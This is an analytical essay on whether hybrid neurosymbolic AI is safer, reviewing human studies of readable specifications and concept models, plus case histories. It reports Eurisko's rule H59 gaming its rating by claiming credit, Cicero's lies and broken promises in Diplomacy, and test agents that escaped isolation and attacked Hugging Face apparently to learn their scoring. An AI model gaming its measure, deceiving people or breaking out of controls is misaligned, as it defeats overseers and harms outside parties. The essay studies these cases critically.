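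Yang contrasts this with tools that study a trained network from outside, and cites an experiment by Basu and colleagues on language models. They found a large gap between what the models represented internally and what they output, and steering the models with several such tools did not reliably close it. This is evidence that neural networks can be hard to correct even when people can partly read their internals. But the experiment did not include a hybrid system. Yang also acknowledges that most existing neurosymbolic models have a small neural component and work only in a narrow field, so the approach is still unproven for something like a general-purpose assistant.

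Researchers could test directly whether hybrid systems are safer by building several agents around the same language model, including one that plans in its own text and another that must carry out a symbolic planner's plan. Each agent would get tasks that it could finish faster by breaking a stated rule, such as a ban on copying private data. In some runs, a person would interrupt the task to order the agent to stop or to give it new instructions. The researchers would count how often each agent broke the rule, carried on after being told to stop, or gave a false account of what it had done.

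Such a study would need far more runs than the Tufts experiment had. Researchers would need about 600 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in rule-breaking from 5% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 0.5% to 0.2%, they would need about 6,000 runs of each.

The experiments would also need an agent with a second neural network that checks its plans against the same rules, written in plain English. If the agent with the symbolic planner did better than the unchecked agent but no better than this one, the benefit would come from having a separate check rather than from using symbols.

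## Experiments on whether people can read symbolic systems

Researchers often claim that symbolic rules are readable without testing this on people. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, the kind of language used for the water-tank shield. Of the 25 papers they found, three cited relevant social science, and none had tested its specifications on anyone except its own authors.

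### Judging a robot's rules

A proof can show that a robot obeys its specification, but somebody has to judge whether the specification is right. Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to do this, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary opponents. Each case combined a starting map with a specification that limited the robot's movements. Participants had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, whether some permitted plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the specification. They earned more money for correct answers.

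Here is an invented specification of this kind. The robot starts in column 1, home is columns 1 and 2, the flag is in column 6 of row 2, and there are no opponents:

`F[0,10](x = 6 and y = 2) and F[0,20](x ≤ 2)`

*F* means "eventually", and the numbers in square brackets give a range of time steps. The formula looks like an order to reach the flag by step 10 and bring it home by step 20. But the robot is already at home at step 0, which satisfies the second half. It can then walk to the flag and stay there, so it obeys the specification and loses the game. To require the right order, an engineer has to put one "eventually" inside the other:

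`F[0,10](x = 6 and y = 2 and F[0,10](x ≤ 2))`

The inner time range now starts when the robot reaches the flag.

The participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, but always answering "valid" would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

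People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be perfect). They were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident in their correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful.

The participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. So unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only problem. The invented example is just as easy to misread in words: "eventually the robot is at the flag, and eventually it is at home".

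This is a warning for anyone who wants a language model to translate specifications for human checkers. A good translation could show that the robot may stop at the flag. But if a fluent, careless translation read "fetch the flag and bring it home", the checker would approve a rule that the robot doesn't have. A fair test of such translations would have to include some wrong ones and count how many people caught them.

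Familiar words can also mislead trained readers. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Vinter and colleagues with computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language. When a specification referred to real-world things, the computer scientists tended to fall back on everyday reasoning about those things instead of following the logic. This gives some support to Wentworth's worry that familiar names make people think they understand a model.

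### Making people work through examples

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practice with examples would help people read symbolic systems. It quotes the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson as saying that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from mistakes in implementing them. If she is right, checking the requirements matters more than proving that the code is correct.

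They recruited 55 people for a similar game, with "always" and "eventually" written as words and two answers, valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw paths that obeyed the specification before they answered. They needed three winning paths to answer "valid" or one losing path to answer "invalid". The software told one of these groups whether each path obeyed the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
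|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing paths | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but these figures leave out eight people who gave up on the task. (The scores aren't comparable with the earlier 45%, because there were fewer answers to choose from.)

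In the group without feedback, about a third of the paths people drew broke the specification. Drawing correct paths didn't always lead to correct answers. When a specification was unsafe, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. If one in 100 permitted paths loses, three paths chosen at random will all win 97% of the time, so three wins are very weak evidence that the specification is safe.

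One participant described a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training checkers to look for such cases, or having software find them. The software would search for unusual behaviour that the specification permits, and the person would only have to say whether it was acceptable. This seems a more promising use of formal specifications than asking people to read them.

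*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates driving scenarios from a safety standard into temporal logic, with the help of a program that generates examples of what a formula allows. The researchers had a background in logic, but still found the program useful for spotting gaps between what they had written and what they meant. This is their own experience, not a test with other people.

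*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which users label example behaviours as acceptable or unacceptable instead of writing a formula. Where possible, they also answer questions in plain language. The program discards every candidate formula that conflicts with a label. If each label removed half of the candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million formulas to about one. But a single wrong label would discard the right formula. If people labelled 95% of the examples correctly, with independent mistakes, they would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time.

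Both flag-game experiments used small, artificial worlds and single sessions, and most participants were new to formal logic. Engineers who knew their system well and had weeks to examine it would probably do better. The results are still evidence against the claim that writing a specification in logic is enough to let anybody see what it permits.

### Noticing a visible model's mistakes

Being able to read a model might also help people notice when it gives a bad answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, not a hybrid system, and added a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants could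 see these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions predicted the same prices for the apartments in the main comparisons, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

People who could see the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense it was easier to understand. But they were no more likely than people with the hidden eight-feature model to follow their model's predictions on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

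The more surprising result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and didn't account for the odd layout. In the first two experiments, people who could see this calculation corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the layout.

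The effect depended on the procedure. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. The disadvantage returned in the fourth, but a message pointing out the unusual layout largely removed it. So designers can probably avoid the harm, but even then, people who saw the calculation weren't significantly better at correcting the mistake than people who didn't.

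Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the visible amounts that the model would overvalue it. They write that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a hidden model. A readable model may therefore help an auditor looking for failures more than a user working through one case after another.

### Correcting a concept inside a model

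The best evidence for readable symbols comes from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One part of such a model estimates whether named concepts are present, such as a striped chest in a picture of a bird. Another part uses only those concepts to predict the answer, such as the bird's species. If a user changes "striped chest" from false to true, the model recalculates the species. Marra and colleagues compare the symbols in many neurosymbolic systems to these concepts. The hybrid car is similar, since changing "pedestrian" to true would make it brake. But the car's last step is a written rule, while a concept bottleneck model usually learns this step from data.

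Koh and colleagues reported that correcting the model's mistaken concepts raised its accuracy. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* that this was an automated test that took the correct values from the dataset. It shows how much perfect corrections would help, but not whether people can make them.

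Furby and colleagues then tested this with people. Twelve dermatology specialists and trainees each diagnosed ten pictures of skin conditions, with help from a model that was right about 70% of them. In a separate study, 104 mostly non-expert participants played blackjack with a model's advice. When the blackjack players could correct the model's concepts, they agreed with it more often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly and their trust was sometimes misplaced. The skin study couldn't show whether corrections helped, because all the participants could make them.

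Five of the 12 specialists never changed a concept, nor did 29 of the 52 blackjack players who could. The model's answer switched after only 14 of the specialists' 93 changes and 29 of the players' 243. The groups of blackjack players were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the players had to use sliders even for facts that could only be true or false.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 705 people, in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). About half judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure", and the others told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model classified eight of them correctly.

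| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the model's concepts gave no significant overall improvement over showing the answer alone. But when the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only its answer. This is the opposite of what happened with the three-bathroom apartment. However, the email result only just reached statistical significance, and the bird study didn't show this effect.

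In the bird study, people who changed at least one concept were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the answer (79%), and also above the model's own 80%. The people who made changes may have been more motivated than the third of participants who never changed anything. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because leaving out the inactive participants made no such difference in the email study. They think correction works best when the task is hard but the concepts are easy to recognise. Most people can see whether a bird has a striped chest, but they may disagree about whether an email puts them under pressure.

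Even the active participants missed about a third of the model's mistakes about birds. A reviewer who misses that many mistakes would be useful as a second check on a harmless task, but too unreliable to be the final check on a dangerous one.

Corrections should work especially well when the user is the authority on the right value, as readers are on their own interests. Furby and colleagues describe a system that recommends documents based on concepts that users can edit. Real users' edits improved its recommendations by 20% to 47%. In driving, by contrast, the right value depends on what is in the road, not on the driver's preferences.

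### Revising the network with logic

Changing a concept fixes one answer, whereas d'Avila Garcez's group wants people to correct the network itself so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* demonstrates the method on an image classifier. The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and pictures that don't. A small additional classifier learns to distinguish the two sets using the network's internal numbers, which turns "stripes" into a term the user can put into logical queries.

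The researchers used a query to check whether the network treats every striped, horse-like animal as a zebra. Across 3,000 pictures, the answer was a truth value of 0.98, where 1 means completely true. The network therefore also classified a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. The researchers added a rule that a striped, horse-like animal is not a zebra unless it is black and white. After five rounds of retraining, the network's agreement with this rule rose from 0.09 to 0.94, and its "zebra" score for the quagga fell to 0.08. It still recognised the quagga as striped and horse-like.

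This shows that a logical rule can change a trained network in the intended direction. The demonstration included no test with users, so it doesn't show that outside users can find the right query or write the right rule. The paper says that writing queries in logic isn't easy and suggests software to help. It recommends logic over ordinary language because logic is unambiguous. But the experiments with the flag game show that people can misunderstand an unambiguous formula, and a user who misunderstands a new rule would train the misunderstanding into the network.

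### Stronger comparisons and larger systems

These experiments mostly compared readable models with models that came with no explanation. The hidden apartment model showed only a price, and the simplest version of the bird model showed only a species. Furby and colleagues gave some participants heat maps of the parts of a picture that mattered to the model, but they added these to the concepts instead of testing them as an alternative. None of the experiments gave people an ordinary neural network with the best current tools for explaining it. A language model's chain of thought or a map of its circuits might be better or worse than named concepts at helping people find mistakes.

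The systems were also tiny. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to avoid overloading people, and Furby and colleagues cite a study in which participants preferred to see no more than 32. In the apartment experiments, the visible model with eight features was already harder to predict than the hidden versions. A driving system with 21 symbols might still be manageable, but nobody could inspect Cyc's tens of millions of rules this way. Large systems would need software to select the few symbols relevant to a decision, and people's ability to find mistakes would depend on that selection too.

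## How hybrid systems have behaved in practice

The robots and classifiers in the experiments had little opportunity to cheat, lie or attack anybody, but a few systems built for other purposes did. Records of those systems can show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes why, but they are a poor guide to how often hybrids fail compared with pure networks, because people write up the striking cases and seldom run a second system for comparison.

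### A rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

Before he started Cyc, Lenat built Eurisko, a program that searched for new concepts and rules of thumb in subjects from number theory to chip design. It contained no neural network, so it wasn't a hybrid, but it is a useful test of the symbolic half alone. It ran into a problem that people now associate mainly with trained networks.

Eurisko stored each concept as a record with named fields, including a "Worth" rating between 0 and 1,000. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes how these ratings changed as the program designed fleets for a space-war game and simulated battles between them. Energy guns started at 500 but fell to 100 because ships could easily carry enough armour to withstand them. Eurisko's rules had records and ratings too, and a rule could examine and change other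 rules just as it could weapons.

Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first rules the program wrote, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest possible rating. He and his colleagues examined the rule but couldn't see why it was so good, so they monitored it while it ran. They found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

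Eurisko favoured rules with high ratings, and a rule could easily get a high rating by adding its name to a list. This led to rules stealing credit, although nobody had given the program that aim.

Lenat had designed the language H59 was written in, but he couldn't explain the rule's success by reading it. He had to watch it run, much as the researchers in the video-game experiment had to move the coin. He then traced the success to one specific rule writing its name in one specific field. Engineers whose neural network was earning high scores in a similar way might not find such a specific cause inside it.

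Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally moved a small amount of code to a protected level that the rules couldn't modify. Explicit records helped him find the fault, but he fixed it by limiting what the rules could change, and engineers can put the same kind of limit on a neural network.

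Eurisko also shows that a symbolic system isn't automatically easy to control. Users couldn't give it orders, only requests, which the program added to its task list with a high priority. It handled interruptions quickly only because its courtesy rules required it. Lenat doesn't report that any request was ignored, and he could presumably have switched off the computer. Still, a courtesy rule is a weak guarantee in a program that rewrites its own rules. Eurisko wrote one rule that called for deleting every machine-written rule, and by luck that rule was among the first it deleted.

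The same kind of search produced Eurisko's best-known success. Lenat entered its fleets in the national tournament for the space-war game in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. In 1981, most other players brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge weapon. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

Some of Eurisko's designs depended on oddities in the more than 100 pages of rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough after the first hit reduced the crew to 100.

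Lenat says that Eurisko found loopholes in the game rather than insights into naval warfare. That was fine for him because he wanted to win the tournament. But a safety specification is also an imperfect description of what people want, and a search that finds loopholes in a rulebook can find them in a specification. Closing them one at a time may not help much. The organisers changed the rules after 1981 and removed most of the fleet's unusual advantages, but the new rules also had loopholes, and Eurisko won the next year with mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

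Lenat reviewed the program's results after about every 12 hours of computer time and removed rules he thought were invalid. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory. His account covers one program and comes from its inventor, so we can't infer from it how common such cheating is. But it does show that a system can game its measure of success even when its knowledge is written as explicit rules.

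### How Cicero's plans steered its messages

Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*, is a hybrid system. In the game, seven players compete for territory in Europe. Before each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their moves at once. Players need allies, but they don't have to keep their promises, and they often gain by betraying each other.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people who weren't told they were facing an AI in those games. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice its opponents' 12.4%.

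Cicero combined a language model with an explicit planner, which itself used neural networks to predict what people would do and how good a position was. It repeated these steps throughout a negotiation:

1. A network trained on human games estimated how likely each player was to make each move, given the board and the conversation.
2. The planner adjusted these estimates towards moves that would benefit the player making them.
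3. The planner chose the move that looked best for Cicero.
4. It passed the language model an "intent", which contained Cicero's planned move and the move it wanted the other player to make.
5. The language model wrote a message to fit the intent, and a set of filters rejected bad messages.

Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message. At the end of the turn, it played the latest version.

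To train the language model, Bakhtin and colleagues needed human messages labelled with the plans behind them. They couldn't use the moves players went on to make as labels, because players sometimes lie or change their minds. So they trained another network to infer the plans, using only conversations that a lie detector had classified as truthful. The language model therefore learned to write messages that matched the plan it received.

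Giving Cicero's language model an explicit plan made it more honest, as measured by whether its messages matched the plan. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of its messages, before any filtering, to be consistent with the plan. The figure was 83% for a model that wasn't given the plan, and 76% for one that was given neither the plan nor the state of the board.

The planner, however, gave promises very little weight. It chose the move *a* with the highest value of

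*u*(*a*) + λ ln τ(*a*)

Here *u*(*a*) is Cicero's expected value from move *a*, and τ(*a*) is the estimated probability that a person would make that move after the same conversation. The constant λ was only 0.003.

Suppose Cicero has promised to leave a province alone, and the network estimates that a person who had said this would keep the promise with probability 0.90 and attack with probability 0.01. (These probabilities are invented.) The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135. Cicero will attack if that raises its expected value by more than this amount.

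A promise therefore mattered only as evidence of what a person would do next, and the formula had no separate penalty for breaking one. Bakhtin and colleagues also used a larger λ to predict the other players, so Cicero expected conversations to guide the other players' moves more than its own. Cicero didn't model how its messages would affect its relationships later in the game, so the planner couldn't account for how a betrayal would affect a player's trust in it.

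### Whether Cicero was honest

Meta (2022) said that Cicero used its plan to control the language model, "informing other players of its plans". Bakhtin and colleagues called Cicero "largely honest and helpful". Marcus and Davis welcomed Cicero that year as a success for structured design. They suggested that machine learning might be more valuable inside highly structured systems, some with neurosymbolic parts, than in ever larger networks.

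Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined transcripts of Cicero's games and judged it much less favorably. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anybody invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind after making the promise to England, because it had already made the plan with Germany.

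Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then proposed to Germany that they attack England together. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it first. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

These examples disprove the claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally, which Park and colleagues attribute to one of its creators. They don't show whether Cicero was "largely" honest, because selected examples can't show how often it was honest.

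In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure broken commitments in 24 new games of Diplomacy that Cicero played with people. Cicero won 20 of them. A program translated messages into moves and flagged a broken commitment whenever a player promised a move and didn't make it.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
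| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to another copy of Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to another person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this count, Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did with each other. But when Wongkamjan and colleagues checked a sample, only about half of the program's flags were correct, and the program missed 29% of the real cases. The program also checked only one message back and couldn't detect a false promise of a general alliance, so it would have missed several of the deceptions that Park and colleagues describe.

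A rate below 1% can also be more serious than it sounds. Cicero sent about 130 messages in each of Meta's 40 games, so a rate of 0.8% would mean roughly one flagged commitment per game. In *Diplomacy*, one well-timed betrayal can decide the result.

The people who played against Cicero knew that there was a bot in the game, and they suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. But they recognised only five of the 45 deliberate lies that people said they had told one another. If they were no better at judging Cicero's messages, their suspicions are weak evidence of how often it lied.

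Deception may not have contributed much to Cicero's victories either. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero with different abilities to communicate. The best form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count as points), and the uncertainty range included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Persuasion could matter more against people, but Cicero seems to have won mainly by choosing better moves.

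### Whether the planner caused the deception

Cicero's planner behaved roughly as the argument from explicit goals predicts, breaking agreements when doing so raised its score. But Cicero's other parts could also produce false messages, and each kind of false message would leave a different trace in a log of Cicero's plans.

| What happened | Likely source | What a log of its plans would show |
|---|---|---|
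| A message contradicted the current plan | Language model, missed by the filters | The contradiction |
| Cicero made an honest promise and dropped it later in the turn | Planner | The change of plan |
| It made a promise about a later turn | Network that imitates people | A predicted move, not a commitment |
| It kept quiet about an attack | Filter for costly messages | The planned attack |
| It said it had a girlfriend | Language model | Nothing relevant |

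The filters missed some messages that contradicted the plan. In a test on 1,013 messages, the filter for such contradictions caught 65% of those it should have.

Promises about later turns had a weaker basis. The planner chose Cicero's move only for the current turn, and a network that imitated people supplied its intended moves for later turns. Cicero could therefore make a firm-sounding promise that the planner had never considered. This may explain the broken agreement to keep an area free of troops. Perhaps it also explains the promise to defend England, since an intent was a list of moves and could not express a condition such as "if somebody attacks you".

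The planner contributed more directly to concealment through the filter for messages that could hurt Cicero's position. Telling opponents the truth about an attack helps them defend themselves, so Cicero calculated how the players would respond to each possible message and rejected those that made its planned move less valuable. If Cicero planned to enter the English Channel and the language model wrote a message to England revealing this, the filter would probably reject it, and Cicero might send a harmless remark about Russia instead. England would then be misled even if every sentence it received were true.

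The planner therefore caused many of the betrayals and some of the concealment, but the language model could make up stories without it. Without a planner, a language model trained on human games would probably have lied too, because the people it imitated did. These studies don't show whether it would have lied more. Finding out would require games in which the same language model played with and without the planner, against similar opponents.

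Cicero's explicit plans make deception easier to investigate. Wongkamjan and colleagues had to ask people to enter their intended moves before each negotiation, but could read Cicero's from its logs. They used these records to measure persuasion, by checking whether a player's final moves followed somebody else's suggestion and differed from the original plan. Investigators could also use the records to separate lies from changes of mind, which they usually can't do from a transcript alone. If Cicero promised to support England while its current plan was to attack, the message was false when Cicero sent it. If the plan changed only afterwards, Cicero broke a promise that had been honest.

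The planner's components can also help people detect deception by others. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's reward model, which estimates how good an outcome is for each player, to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. Roughly, a proposal is suspicious if accepting it would hurt the recipient and benefit the proposer.

Engineers could also have made Cicero's promises binding. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes *Diplomacy* agents that negotiate joint plans as formal contracts, which the players have to follow. In a version of Cicero built this way, agreeing to leave a province alone would remove every attack on it from the planner's options. This change would be simple to make in an explicit planner, but no comparably simple change would do the same in an end-to-end network. Cicero would probably win less often, though, because it would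 have to keep its promises to players who had already broken theirs, unless the contract included an exception.

### Agents that attacked another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of language-model agents when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face. These agents were hybrids only under the broad definition, which counts a network that uses software tools as neurosymbolic.

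METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August, the same month OpenAI published its own technical report. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

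Like H59, OpenAI's agents directed their effort at the measure of success instead of the task. Lenat's diagnosis applies to both cases. A system that can reach the machinery that evaluates it, or the safeguards around it, may interfere with them. But H59 could only inflate its rating inside Lenat's program, while OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

The incident can be read as evidence against hybrids. If calling code means relying on symbolic AI, as Marcus holds, then symbolic AI played an important part in the attack. A language model that could only produce text couldn't have broken into anything without a person to carry out its suggestions. Anyone who credits the success of coding agents to their symbolic parts has to count the incidents against those parts too.

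On the other reading, the agents lacked what advocates of hybrids mean by symbolic knowledge. Their tools carried out instructions, but a neural network determined what to attack and why. Marcus can consistently take this view, since he calls neurosymbolic AI only a starting point. A narrow hybrid might have had an explicit list of permitted targets and a component that checked every action against it. A request to an outside company's servers would then have failed the check, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

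The second reading is more accurate about where the decisions came from, but it is weaker as a defence of hybrids because the agents did have explicit controls around them. Software and network settings were meant to isolate the agents, and they failed. A list of permitted targets would have been the same general type of control, so it would have needed enforcement at a point the agents couldn't reach or bypass. Such enforcement depends much more on computer security than on whether the agents reason with symbols.

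The incident shows that giving a neural network reliable symbolic tools can increase the harm done by its bad choices. It involved no narrow hybrids, so it can't settle whether they would behave better.

### Rules and networks on the road

Self-driving cars look like the best place to compare designs, because they drive many millions of miles and crashes are easier to count than failures such as lying. Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving code with an end-to-end network in 2024. Waymo has kept more explicit structure, including a separate check on the path its networks propose. But Waymo also relies on large neural networks, so the two companies differ in how much explicit structure they use.

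Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has given the clearest argument for a layer of rules. In 2017, its engineers pointed out that it would take about a billion hours of driving to show with test drives alone that a car causes less than one death per billion hours. Every significant change to the software could then require a new test. They instead proposed a set of explicit rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and argued that a car that follows them will never be at fault in a crash.

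One of the rules sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*c*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *w* is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the time the car behind takes to respond. The rule is based on the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at rate *a* until it responds and then brakes at only rate *b*, while the car in front brakes as hard as possible, at rate *c*.

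Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8 (all in metres per second squared). The minimum distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, so a car following 50 metres behind satisfies the rule.

As with a shield, the result depends on the rule's inputs. If the car in front is moving at 10 metres per second but the perception system reports 20, the check still passes at 50 metres, even though the true minimum distance is about 62. The rule's assumptions about the road can also be wrong, since a car on ice can't brake at 4 metres per second squared.

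Nvidia, which sells computers and software for cars, combines the two approaches. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a system in which an end-to-end model drives as long as a separate evaluator predicts with enough confidence that it can handle the situation. Otherwise a conventional driving system, whose decisions engineers can trace, takes over. The model is the default because it should usually drive better, and the conventional system covers cases where that is uncertain. Much depends on the evaluator, because if it mistakenly rates the model as reliable, the model stays in control.

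Crash statistics can't show how much such layers help. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the cities it serves, and Tesla reports fewer crashes per mile in cars that use its driver-assistance software than in cars that don't. It is tempting to compare the two companies' figures and attribute the difference to their software, but at least four other things differ:

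- Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras.
- Waymo operates in areas that it has mapped in detail, and Tesla's customers can use its software on a much wider range of roads.
- Most of Tesla's miles have a person in the driver's seat, who may prevent a crash that the software would have caused.
- The companies' statistics don't count the same events as crashes.

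These differences can easily be larger than any effect of the software. Suppose two fleets use identical software that has one crash per million miles on motorways and four in cities. A fleet that does 90% of its driving on motorways will have 1.3 crashes per million miles, and one that does 90% in cities will have 3.7. If the first fleet's operator counts only crashes in which an airbag inflates, a quarter of the total, its published rate will be about 0.3. If the second fleet's operator counts every crash, that fleet will appear more than ten times as dangerous.

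The comparison with human drivers has related problems. Older cars have fewer safety features, people drive in weather that a robotaxi company may avoid, and the police never hear about many minor crashes. Researchers can correct for some of this by comparing crashes of the same severity on the same streets. Even a perfect correction would show only that the whole system is safer than a human driver, not whether its rules or its networks make it safer.

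A company could measure the effect of a rule layer by running it silently in cars that an end-to-end network drives, recording each action the layer would have blocked without intervening. Engineers could then check how many crashes and near misses it would have prevented, and how often it would have braked for no reason, which can cause a rear-end crash. They would also need to check what the perception system reported each time, because the rule layer can't react to a pedestrian that the network has missed.
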